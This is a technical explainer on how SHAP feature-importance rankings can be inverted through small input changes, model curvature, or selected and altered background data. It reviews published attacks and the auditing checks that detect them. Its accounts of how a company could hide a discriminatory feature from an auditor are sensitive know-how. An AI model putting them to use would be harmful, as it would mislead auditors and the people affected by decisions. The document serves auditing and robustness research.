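The prediction is the same and the ranking has flipped. Feature a even lost credit although its value went up.

The reordering comes from the two single-feature coalitions. When only a is known, SHAP runs the model on the hybrid input (a,0), where the output v(a) is a + 0.2 sin(50a). One full wave of this ripple is about 0.126 long, so the change of 0.063 takes a from a crest to the next trough. The ripple falls by 0.4 while a itself adds 0.063, so v(a) drops by about 0.34. When only b is known, the output is b − 0.2 sin(50b), and a change of the same size takes b from a trough to a crest. The ripple in the full prediction depends on the difference a − b, which grows by twice as much, so that ripple goes through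 one full wave and returns to its starting height.

In both columns, v(a) and v(b) happen to add up to the prediction, so the SHAP values equal the single-feature coalition values. Few real models have such a regular ripple. The example only shows that a model can respond to the same small change differently on the real input than on the hybrid inputs.

### Slopes and curvature

An attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradients to find such a change instead of relying on trial and error. Interventional SHAP values are weighted sums of the model's outputs on the real input and the hybrid inputs, so their slopes are the same weighted sums of the model's slopes at those points. Together, these slopes form the gradient of the explanation, which shows how each SHAP value would respond to a tiny change in each feature. The gradient of the prediction shows which directions leave the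 output unchanged. To a first approximation, d features allow d − 1 independent directions of this kind, so an attacker has far more to choose from in a picture with thousands of pixels than in a form with ten entries.

Slopes describe only very small steps. Suppose we raise a and lower b by some amount t. In the example, the lead of a over b is then

$$\phi_a-\phi_b=2t+0.4\cos(50t)$$

At t = 0 the lead is 0.4 and its slope is 2. If the slope stayed at 2, an attacker would have to decrease t by 0.2 to erase the lead. But the cosine term makes the slope change quickly, at an initial rate of −0.4 × 50² = −1000. The lead falls to zero by about t = 0.035, and at t = π/50 the deficit is 0.274.

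Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. A ripple in the model's output can be too small to matter for any prediction and still curve enough for a small change in the input to reorder the SHAP values.

### The first attacks, on pictures

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced attacks of this kind in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They worked with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most for an image classifier's decision. They worried that a doctor might use the highlighted part of a scan to choose where to take a biopsy, when a nearly identical scan with the same diagnosis could highlight a different area.

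The experiments used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and a small pretrained network called SqueezeNet. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT produced the feature-importance maps. The attacks limited the change to each pixel and kept the predicted class, without significantly changing the network's confidence. In one example, a picture of a truck kept its label while the highlighted region moved to a cloud above the truck.

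Random noise also changed the rankings. Randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 8 units left an average overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change, for all three methods. So some of the measured fragility occurs even without an attacker. Neighbouring pixels often have nearly equal scores, so their order changes easily. Random noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, whereas the deliberate attacks did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

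Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect with the Hessian H, the table of a model's second derivatives. For a small change δ, the gradient of the score S changes by roughly

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

A linear model's second derivatives are all zero, so its gradient map is the same for every input. The simplest model whose gradient map can change applies one nonlinear unit to a weighted sum of the pixels. Tiny changes to many pixels can then add up to a large relative change in the gradient, which is why images with more pixels tend to be more fragile. But the relative change is the same for every pixel, so their ranking stays fixed. Reordering them requires several units that respond to different combinations of pixels, as in any real network.

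For the single unit, the direction that most changes the explanation also most changes the prediction. In larger networks the two directions can be close to perpendicular, as Ghorbani and colleagues found when they measured the angle between them for 1,000 small images. An attacker can then change the explanation a great deal with little effect on the prediction.

#### Any explanation the attacker likes

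Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the false explanation in advance. For instance, they altered a picture of a dog until its explanation looked like that of a cat picture. They tested six explanation methods, none of them SHAP, on the VGG-16 network, attacking 100 random ImageNet pictures for each method. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, and every classification stayed the same. The median change across the full list of class outputs was only about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

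Their theory concerns the surface of all inputs that share the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to a contour line on a map. Where a contour bends sharply, a hiker who walks a short way along it finds that "uphill" now points somewhere else. For the gradient h scaled to length 1, they prove that

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\;d_g(p,p_0)$$

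where λ_max is the strongest curvature of the surface near the two inputs p and p₀, and d_g is the distance between them along the surface. If the surface winds back and forth, that distance can be much longer than the straight line, so two pictures that look identical can have very different gradients. The theorem assumes a smooth network whose gradient never gets close to zero. Most image classifiers consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature has no finite value. Both teams therefore computed their changes on a smoothed copy of the network and then confirmed that they worked on the original.

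Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the explanation methods worked correctly. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at a given input, and the network is sensitive to different pixels at the two inputs. Both SHAP rankings in the sine example are likewise exact.

### Which of these results apply to SHAP?

Two of the attacked methods are closely related to SHAP estimators. DeepLIFT with one reference image is the simplest case of DeepSHAP, and Integrated Gradients is the single-baseline counterpart of GradientSHAP. Sarpong and Commey note that the usual version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps between input and reference shrink. The attacks on these two methods are therefore direct evidence that DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are vulnerable with one background image, and weaker evidence that they are vulnerable with many.

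The curvature theorem covers only the plain gradient, and it does not transfer to KernelSHAP, which compares outputs on hybrid inputs that can be far from the real one. The sine example shows how far the methods can come apart:

| Method | Original input (a, b) | Altered input (a, b) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP, or KernelSHAP with all coalitions | 1.24, 0.84 | 0.90, 1.17 | inverted |
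| GradientSHAP, with unlimited draws and no added noise | 11.40, −9.33 | 1.10, 0.97 | a first both times |
| Plain gradient | 11, −9 | 11, −9 | unchanged |

The plain gradient is the same at both inputs because the ripple in the prediction is at the same point of its wave at each. GradientSHAP averages the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. For the original input, a and b are equal all along this line, so the slopes stay at 11 and −9. For the altered input, the line runs through one full wave, so both slopes average 1. The GradientSHAP values shrink to about a tenth of their original size, but a still ranks first. A change that inverts one kind of SHAP ranking can therefore leave another unchanged.

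Decision trees give the attacker no useful gradient, but an inversion is still possible. Take a tree that first splits on b, with the baseline (0,0):

- If b is 0, the output is 3 when a is at least 0.5, and otherwise 0.
- If b is 1, the output is 4 when a is at least 0.2, and otherwise 2.

For the input (0.51, 1), the prediction is 4, v(a) is 3 and v(b) is 2, so the SHAP values are 2.5 for a and 1.5 for b. Lowering a to 0.49 leaves the prediction at 4, because the threshold of 0.5 applies only when b is 0. In the hybrid input for a alone, b is 0, so v(a) drops to 0 and the SHAP values become 1 for a and 3 for b. Anyone who can read the tree can see its thresholds, and someone whose value is close to a threshold can cross it by accident.

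### What limits the effect?

SHAP usually averages over many background records, and their ripples can cancel. Suppose we add a second record, (π/50, π/50), to the baseline in the sine example. It lies half a wave from the first, so wherever a hybrid input made with one record is on a crest, the matching input made with the other is in a trough. Both features of the original input now have SHAP values of 1.005, while the altered input has 1.068 for a and 0.942 for b. The same change in the input now only breaks a tie, in favour of a, the feature that increased.

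The waves cancel exactly here because we chose the second record to make them cancel. With real background data, they would only partly cancel, which still helps. Averaging doesn't reduce a response that all the records share, such as an interaction that pushes the output the same way whatever the missing values are.

Averaging over coalitions has a similar effect. With ten features instead of two, the two single-feature coalitions account for only 1/9 of the weight in one feature's lead over another. If the ripple affected only those coalitions, the change that moved the lead by 0.67 in the example would move it by less than 0.08. To invert a clear ranking, an attacker has to shift many coalition values in the same direction.

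#### A bound on the change

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, turn these considerations into a guarantee. Removal-based methods, which include SHAP and LIME, measure a feature's influence by taking features away and observing the output. For interventional SHAP with d features, they prove that

$$\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le 2\sqrt d\;L\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

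The theorem's main assumption is that the model is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning that its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. This must hold for all inputs, including unrealistic hybrids. The theorem concerns exact SHAP values, though Lin and colleagues extend the analysis to values estimated from a sample of replacement records.

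A coalition value is an average of model outputs, so it too can change by at most L times the size of δ. Each SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two coalition values, so it can change by at most twice that. The Euclidean length of the change across all d SHAP values is therefore at most 2√d · L times the size of δ.

The difference formula gives a more useful bound for rankings. The gap between the SHAP values of i and j is an average of differences between two coalition values, so it can change by at most 2L times the size of δ, however many features there are. If the two SHAP values have the same sign, the features' order cannot change as long as this bound is smaller than the gap.

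In the sine example, L is about 14.2 and the attacker's change has length 0.089. The theorem limits the movement of the SHAP values to 3.57, and they moved by 0.48. The lead of 0.4 is guaranteed to survive only changes shorter than 0.014, about a sixth the length of the attacker's.

The bound is usually this loose. Lin and colleagues tested the theorem on a logistic regression with four features, using 2,500 pairs of a test input and a random change for each type of SHAP. The bound always held, with a wide margin. If the trained model matched the coefficients that generated the data, L would be about 1.5, and for a change of length 1 the bound would permit a shift of 5.9, which is impossible for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Random changes are also a mild test, since an attacker would look for the worst one.

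Lin and colleagues call the Lipschitz assumption mild because most neural networks satisfy it with some L. But finding a good value of L for a realistic network takes a lot of computation, and a large L makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. Decision trees have no finite L because their outputs jump at thresholds, so the theorem does not cover TreeSHAP on ordinary tree ensembles. Still, the assumption is weaker than the one behind the corresponding results for gradient explanations, which require the slope itself to change slowly. The ripple in the example has a tolerable maximum slope, but its slope changes too quickly for those gradient results to be useful.

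#### Conditional SHAP has a weaker guarantee

For conditional SHAP, L becomes L + 2BM in the bound, where B is the model's largest absolute output and M limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features can change when the known ones change. If all features are independent, M is 0 and the bound stays the same. For two standardised features with a joint normal distribution, a formula by Lin and colleagues gives an M of about 1.05 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 5 at 0.99. At a perfect correlation, M is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, although the SHAP values in their experiment changed by a moderate amount. The changes were still larger for conditional than for interventional SHAP, as the theory predicts.

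Conditional SHAP is less robust than interventional SHAP to small input changes because changing a known feature also changes the values that SHAP fills in for the others. It is more robust when someone alters the model instead. Lin and colleagues prove that the SHAP values of two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest gap between the models' outputs. The bound for interventional SHAP uses the largest gap over all inputs, including impossible combinations of feature values, while the bound for conditional SHAP uses only the gap on real data.

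Other researchers try to certify individual explanations, for example by proving that no small change to the input will alter the order of the scores. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes the literature on certified explanations as still emerging.

### What tests on SHAP have measured

Mia and Pritom tested SHAP on tabular data on phishing, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops. Their models were logistic regression, boosted trees and two neural networks. They altered inputs with Baniecki and Biecek's evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, and computed SHAP values with TreeSHAP, DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and a version for linear models. The search could change only numerical features, and each dataset had between 3 and 28 of these.

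The rankings barely changed. In the case described in most detail, a malicious file scored by logistic regression, the rank correlation between the original and new order was 0.92, where 1 means no change. In the other cases it was between 0.95 and 1. Some of the altered values were far higher than anything in the original data, which broke the requirement to stay close to the original, yet the attack still reordered little.

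The logistic regression result is expected because SHAP values in a linear model change only in proportion to changes in the input, so small changes can reorder only features that were almost tied. The other results are harder to interpret. A rank correlation can stay high even when the top of the list changes. With eight features, swapping first and second place still gives 0.976. Mia and Pritom also ran the search for far fewer rounds on neural networks, where ripples are most likely.

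Mia and Pritom tested a second attack on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, using one of the neural networks and 50 inputs per dataset. They counted the attack as successful if the prediction stayed the same and the explanation came close to a chosen target. It never succeeded on three of the datasets, and it succeeded for four of the 50 inputs (8%) on the online shops. The attack's developers had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on different malware data. The gap may partly reflect differences in implementation, since no code was available and Mia and Pritom rebuilt the method from its description. In the successful case they show, the features kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.975, and the altered website's domain name had a fractional number of characters.

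Many columns in tabular data hold whole numbers or categories, which is a real obstacle for these attacks because an applicant can't have 2.06 children. However, both attacks were designed to work without access to the model's internals. Their failure shows that these methods are weak, but not what an attacker who can compute the gradient of the explanation would achieve on the same tables. Sharma and colleagues did see marked shifts in the importance of header length and of the TCP and UDP features in network traffic, but they used evasion attacks.

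#### Pictures again, without access to the model

Attacks on pictures still look much stronger. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, attacked DeepSHAP in a single step, using only the model's predictions and explanations. Their method blends faint traces of a picture from another class into the original. They used ImageNet and two networks, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16, and compared the attack with random noise. The table gives the total absolute change in the SHAP values, as a percentage of the original total, and the average change in the model's confidence:

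| Network | Strength of the attack | Change in SHAP values, attack / noise | Change in confidence, attack / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Few pixels, faint | 11.5% / 15.1% | 0.33% / 0.14% |
| ResNet-18 | More pixels, faint | 49.0% / 41.9% | 1.45% / 0.62% |
| ResNet-18 | Most pixels, strong | 110.6% / 96.4% | 16.8% / 6.9% |
| ViT-B16 | Few pixels, faint | 25.9% / 11.0% | 0.34% / 0.06% |
| ViT-B16 | More pixels, faint | 88.6% / 41.1% | 1.44% / 0.29% |
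| ViT-B16 | Most pixels, strong | 188.8% / 122.0% | 13.0% / 2.7% |

On the transformer, the faint attack changed the SHAP values about twice as much as noise did and hardly affected the model's confidence. On ResNet-18, however, when the attack altered few pixels, noise changed the SHAP values more than the attack did at every strength. In the strongest setting, noise changed them almost as much as the attack did, with less than half the effect on confidence. Most of the change in ResNet-18's SHAP values therefore seems to come from ordinary sensitivity to any disturbance.

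The percentages also do not measure rank inversion. If every SHAP value doubled, the change would be 100% but the order would stay the same. In the sine example, a change of 33% was enough to put the second feature first. Pesce and colleagues did not report ranks, so their figures show that the SHAP values are unstable but not how often the top-ranked region of the picture changed.

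## How does the choice of background data reorder SHAP values?

Interventional SHAP compares the input with the background records, so whoever picks those records can reorder the features without changing the model or the input.

### A weighted average over records

Let w_j be the weight of background record z_j, where the weights add up to 1. SHAP software normally gives every record the same weight, and leaving a record out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The SHAP value of feature i for the input x is then

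$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_i(x,z_j)$$

where φ_i(x, z_j) is the SHAP value with z_j as the only background record. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove this general form, of which the simple mean over records is the case with equal weights. If 0.1 of the weight moves from one record to another, the SHAP value changes by 0.1 times the difference between its values for those two records.

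With the model 3a + b + 2ab and the input (1,1) again, the SHAP values against the record (0,0) are 4 for a and 2 for b. Against the record (1,0), a gets 0, because it has the same value in the record as in the input, and b gets 3. If a share w of the background consists of (1,0) and the rest of (0,0), the SHAP values are 4 − 4w for a and 2 + w for b. Feature a ranks first as long as w is below 0.4. With equal shares, the values are 2 and 2.5, so b ranks first, although the prediction is still 6.

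An average can't leave the range of the numbers that go into it, so no mix of these two records can push b below 2 or above 3. If one feature has a larger positive SHAP value than another against every available record, no choice of weights will reverse their order. An attacker limited to real records therefore depends on what the dataset contains.

### The linear case

In a linear model, where each SHAP value is the coefficient times the distance from the background mean, only that mean matters.

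Suppose a lender's risk score is 3a + b, where a is 1 for applicants from a certain neighbourhood and b is 1 for those who have missed a payment. A third feature, c, is in the records, but its coefficient is zero. The table shows the SHAP values for an applicant with a = b = 1:

| Background mean of (a, b) | a | b | c | Average background prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
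| (0.9, 0) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 2.7 |

In the second row, nine in ten background records come from the applicant's own neighbourhood. The missed payment ranks first, as it would whenever more than two thirds of the records came from there. The SHAP values add up to 4 in the first row and 1.3 in the second. Both totals satisfy efficiency, because the average background prediction rises from 0 to 2.7. The model adds 3 points for the neighbourhood in both rows.

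Feature c has a SHAP value of zero whatever its background mean, because its weight is zero. It can at most tie for last place, for example with feature a if every background record comes from the neighbourhood. By the null-player property, any feature that a model ignores everywhere has a SHAP value of zero, so the choice of background can only reorder features that the model uses.

Changing the background to demote a feature for some people can promote it for others. With a background mean of 0.9, an applicant from outside the neighbourhood gets −2.7 for a, compared with 0 under the first background. If half of the explained applicants live in the neighbourhood, the mean absolute SHAP value of a is 1.5 under either background. Its global rank is therefore harder to change than its rank in one person's refusal letter.

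#### Common values get little credit

Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends movers for a job only if they are both male and good at lifting. It treats the two features identically, and the applicant to explain has both. Any difference between their SHAP values must therefore come from the background:

| Background | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% men, 50% good lifters | 0.05 | 0.45 |
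| All four combinations equally common | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Most people in the first background are men, so replacing the applicant's sex with a value from the records rarely changes anything. If the proportions were reversed, with 50% men and 90% good lifters, the two SHAP values could swap. A company in a male-dominated trade could therefore get a reassuring explanation of a discriminatory model, without intending to deceive, just by using its own applicants as the background.

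Effects in opposite directions can also cancel when SHAP values are averaged over the background data. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. In more than 60% of the comparisons with a single background record, the hour of the day had the largest absolute value of all five features. Its average SHAP value was only 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature, because it raised the prediction relative to some records and lowered it relative to others.

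### Compared with whom?

Each of these rankings is a correct answer to a different question. Kumar and colleagues interpret SHAP values as an answer to "Why this prediction rather than the average?" and point out that the average may not match any realistic case. For instance, if a model outputs only 0 or 1, an average of 0.5 matches nobody's score. Merrick and Taly therefore want the person who receives the explanation to choose the comparison group deliberately. A student whose essay gets a B+ from grading software probably wants to know how it differs from A− essays, so a comparison with all essays would be less useful.

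They tried this on a loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. The model rejected it, under a threshold that accepted 15% of applications. The SHAP values depended on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

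The first two places stayed the same, but an applicant who saw only the first row would conclude that debt, credit score and income had nothing to do with the rejection. That row mainly compares one rejected applicant with other rejected applicants, because most applicants were rejected.

The top feature can change as well. For a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, Merrick and Taly explained an unexpectedly low score for a well-educated person:

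| Comparison group | Top feature | Its SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| All records | Marital status | −0.10 |
| A group with 2.1% of the records | Education | −0.47 |
| A group with 4.4% of the records | Capital gains | −0.70 |
| Artificial records with values drawn uniformly | Capital gains | −0.79 |

The two small groups came from sorting the records by the explanations they produced, so the table shows how much the choice of background data can change the ranking, not how much rankings typically vary. The last row is the hardest to defend because it compares the person with a population that does not exist. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data, but almost every artificial record had some.

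A narrow comparison group can be reasonable. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* explains a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death within 15 years. When the comparison group is the general population, his age and sex dominate the explanation. When it includes only older men, age matters less, sex drops out of the explanation, and physical activity matters much more. An epidemiologist would usually prefer the second comparison, because the effects of age and sex on mortality are already well known.

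The choice of background data can also hide discrimination. A feature that has the same value in the input and in every background record gets a SHAP value of exactly zero, however strongly the model uses it. If a lender explains a woman's refusal by comparing her only with other women, sex gets a value of zero. The SHAP values correctly explain why she was refused when other women were not, but they don't show whether a man with the same finances would have got the loan.

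Background data is suitable if the comparison group it defines fits the reader's question and the records represent that group. The data in the medical example is suitable if the doctor knows that the comparison is with older men. The lender's records don't represent the stated group if the lender writes "compared with our applicants" but nine in ten records come from one neighbourhood.

Selecting background records can be legitimate. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) picks a small set of records that represents the full data better than a random sample, and often matches the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many records. *RelShap* (2026) finds that drawing the background from the training data or the full dataset makes no important difference if their distributions are similar, but warns that a heavily skewed or manipulated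 background can cause large distortions. Rankings also differ somewhat between honest random samples, one of the sources of variation described in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026).

### An audit with selected records

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) measures how far a dishonest company could lower a sensitive feature's SHAP value by choosing which real records to give an auditor.

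In their scenario, the auditor already knows that the model gives one group, such as women, lower scores on average than another. This gap doesn't prove that the model uses gender. Laberge and colleagues simulated hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects, in which the decision depended only on height and muscle mass. The simulated employer hired 73.3% of the men and 11.0% of the women. A company with a gap like this could argue that its model uses only strength, so the auditor uses SHAP to check.

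The auditor explains the women's predictions with men as the background, then averages the SHAP values for each feature. The values keep their signs, unlike in the usual global ranking, so they add up to the gap between the two groups' average scores. A large negative value for gender would show that the model relies on it directly. To protect privacy and save computing time, the company hands over only a sample of its records. This is not unusual, since parts of the SHAP software also reduce any background of more than 100 records to a random 100.

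#### Why selection can work at all

In this comparison, every explained person differs in gender from every background record. If the model added a fixed amount for men, gender would have the same SHAP value against each man, so the company could not change that value by selecting different men. The company can lower the value only if the effect of gender depends on other features.

Suppose a model gives 1 point to men who work long hours and 0 to everyone else, and an auditor uses SHAP to explain the score of a woman who works long hours. If the background contains only men who also work long hours, her gender gets −1 and her hours get 0. If it contains only men who work short hours, she and the men all score 0, but SHAP assigns −0.5 to her gender and 0.5 to her hours. Gender therefore looks half as important with the short-hours background as with the long-hours one. Flexible models such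 as neural networks and tree ensembles usually contain many interactions like this.

#### Results on four datasets

Laberge and colleagues trained neural networks, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, and reported 46 attacks. They used neural networks only on COMPAS and Adult Income, because the other two datasets have too many features to calculate SHAP values exactly for models other than trees.

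| Dataset | Records | Sensitive feature | Gap in average scores | Median fall in its SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,150 | Race | 0.11 to 0.12 | about 90% |
| Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) | 41,175 | Age 30 to 60, or not | 0.10 to 0.11 | about 90% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Gender | 0.19 to 0.20 | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Whether at least 90% of residents are white | 0.50 to 0.54 | about 50% |

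In one attack on Adult Income, gender moved from the most negative SHAP value to sixth place. Results varied between attacks, and Laberge and colleagues concede that luck plays a part. On both Adult Income and Communities and Crime, a single attack achieved a 90% fall. The simulated auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the selection of background data.

This is cleaner evidence of rank inversion than the experiments with retrained networks, where some predictions also changed. Here the model and its predictions stay the same, so any change in the ranking comes from the background data. However, the percentages measure the change in the size of one SHAP value, not in its rank, and a dominant feature can still rank first after a 50% fall. They also don't show the starting value, since falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and from 0.02 to 0.002 are both 90%.

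Laberge and colleagues note that their attack targets a single sensitive feature and applies only to interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP is not a fixed weighted average of single-record explanations, because the relevant records depend on which features are already known. The attack also does not work on TreeSHAP run without separate background data, since the auditor then needs no sample from the company.

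The first limit matters because other columns, such as relationship and marital status in Adult Income, can stand in for gender. When Laberge and colleagues targeted gender and these two columns at once in preliminary tests, they considerably reduced the SHAP values of two of the three, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. An auditor who adds up the SHAP values of related columns would therefore still see part of the bias.

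### Records that someone has altered

The earlier approach changed the values in the background records instead of choosing among real ones. In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) introduced a method of this kind that works on any type of model and tested it on healthcare and finance prediction tasks. They present it partly as a way for honest users to check how stable an explanation is. According to their survey, the experiments used boosted trees and covered both local and global SHAP.

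Laberge and colleagues ran this approach on their four datasets and found that the altered records often made it detectable. The method ignores how the columns are related when it changes values, so it can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A model's output for such a person is unpredictable. As a result, the predictions for the altered background no longer resembled those for the company's real records, which the auditor had already seen.

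The auditor quickly detected the altered records in Marketing (20 features) and Communities and Crime (98 features). The more features a record has, the harder it is to change some of them and keep the record plausible. The auditor detected altered records less often in Adult Income, but the SHAP value of gender fell by at most about 15% there, even after two and a half hours of computation. These figures come from a rival team's version of a method that did not require the altered data to stay close to the original, so they do not show that altered records are always easy to detect.

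A related study suggests which models are most exposed. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) attacked partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies and the others keep their values from the data. They altered the other features' values and measured how much the curve's shape changed. On data about heart patients, the average change was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a single decision tree. These numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

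The linear model's explanation changed very little, which fits the role of interactions in the audit example. If a model adds up separate effects, changing the other columns moves the curve up or down without altering its shape. Complexity alone does not determine how much an explanation depends on its background data. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that complex models are more vulnerable, and their boosted trees did become easier to manipulate as they grew, but the single tree's explanation moved about 40 times as far as that of the random forest, which consists of many trees.

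## How can an auditor tell a manipulated ranking from ordinary instability?

An auditor who recomputes a company's SHAP ranking can get a different order even if nobody manipulated it, because much SHAP software draws background records and coalitions at random. The auditor first needs to know the noise floor, which is how much the ranking changes between runs that use the same model, input and settings but different random draws.

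### How much do honest rankings change?

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, researchers repeatedly explained the same neural network's prediction for one loan applicant, a 94% probability of bad credit risk. In one run, the top three features were the loan amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of five runs.

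The study covered four datasets and five types of model. The researchers ran KernelSHAP five times for each record, with a new random sample of 100 background records each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows how often two runs disagreed for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Different top three | Different first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
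| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The percentages for the top three measure changes in which features are included, not changes in their order. The researchers set a baseline using randomly shuffled rankings, but it was so low that replacing a single feature exceeded it.

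They also measured the Euclidean distance between the two lists of SHAP values. By that measure, the share of pairs above the random baseline rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Both results can be true because near-ties are common. If the third and fourth features have SHAP values of 0.021 and 0.020, lowering the first value by 0.001 and raising the second by 0.001 swaps their ranks, but the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists is only about 0.0014.

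The distance baseline was also lenient. It assumes that the absolute SHAP values sum to 0.4, which gives a threshold of about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit. Explanations from random samples were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from one that used all the training data. A result of 0% therefore does not mean that the SHAP values were identical or even especially stable.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found the opposite pattern, in which one SHAP value changed a lot but the ranking barely changed. Patel trained a random forest to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the forest. With three equally wide bands, the SHAP value of age typically moved by 0.0215, 59 times as much as between two runs on the original data. With ten bands, it still moved 2.4 to 3.4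 times as much as between runs. But the median overlap between the old and new top three features was 100% in every setting, and the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979.

Recoding age changes more than the presentation of the data. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, it has exactly the same effect as rounding age in both the record being explained and the background records. The predicted class changed for up to 5.8% of the 120 people tested, so some of the shift in the SHAP values reflects a real change in the model's output.

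These results come from one feature, one dataset and one forest. Patel's noise floor is not comparable with the one in the table, because Patel's repeated runs appear to have used the same 40 background records, so only the sampled coalitions varied. An auditor has to measure the noise floor of both the SHAP values and the ranks for the model and settings being audited.

A mismatch between the reported ranking and the auditor's is stronger evidence of manipulation when honest runs rarely disagree. Suppose manipulation always made the reported top feature differ from the auditor's. On German Credit, where honest runs disagree about the top feature 4.4% of the time, a mismatch would be about 23 times as likely with manipulation as without it. On Give Me Some Credit, it would be only 2.3 times as likely.

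### Draw the background independently

If the auditor suspects that a company has selected its background records, the simplest response is to draw new ones. In the earlier example, where the risk score is 3a + b, the lender lowered the SHAP value of the neighbourhood feature a to 0.3 by filling 90% of its background with people from the applicant's neighbourhood.

Suppose only 20% of all applicants live there. A random sample of 100 applicants will contain about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of 4. The SHAP value of a is 3 times the share of records from elsewhere, so the auditor should get about 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The lender's 0.3 is more than 17 standard deviations below that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

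This check is stronger than inspecting the company's sample, since Laberge and colleagues showed that a carefully selected sample can pass statistical tests. But the auditor must be able to draw from all the records, because the company may already have filtered the pool. The auditor must also use the comparison group the company claims to have used. An independently drawn comparison group does not help if someone has changed the model or the input.

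### Repeat with other seeds and larger samples

A company can run SHAP several times and report the ranking it likes best, without manipulating anything. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, five runs with the FT-Transformer disagreed about the top feature for 67.7% of applicants, so the company could choose between at least two "main reasons" for each of those decisions. An auditor can check whether the reported ranking is typical by repeating the run with different seeds, the numbers that start the random draws.

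Larger samples reduce the noise. When the researchers increased the background from 100 to 1,600 records, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, the share rounded to zero with all 313 training records. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks with most sampling methods, even with all 790 training records. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, and the software sampled at most 1,024 of them. An auditor may therefore have to increase the number of coalitions as well as background records.

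A stable ranking can still be manipulated. In the three-feature example, the altered model outputs s on real records and u on impossible ones, and the exact SHAP ranking for the record (1,1,0) puts u first. More runs and larger samples only bring the estimates closer to this misleading result.

Shortcuts used in good faith can also produce a stable ranking that differs from the full-data result. A common one, k-means, replaces the background data with a small set of typical records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

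Rerunning SHAP also does not reveal an altered input, because every run explains the same altered record. The auditor can run SHAP on several slightly different copies of that record. If the feature order keeps changing, the ranking is fragile, though this does not show whether anyone chose the input deliberately.

### Check the sum and compare estimators

If the SHAP values do not add up to the total that efficiency requires, someone may have edited the numbers, the estimator may have failed, or the explanation may belong to another model. In the earlier steep-step example, GradientSHAP's values added up to 0.2 instead of 1.2.

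The multiplicity study reports a discrepancy of this kind in its own results. For some neural networks, sums from separate runs implied predictions for the same record that differed by up to 0.22 on Give Me Some Credit. The study therefore warns that the background data may not explain all of the difference between those runs.

A correct sum of SHAP values is weak evidence against manipulation, because the values behind manipulated rankings also add up. In Patel's 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations, the sum was never off by more than rounding error, because KernelSHAP forces the values to add up.

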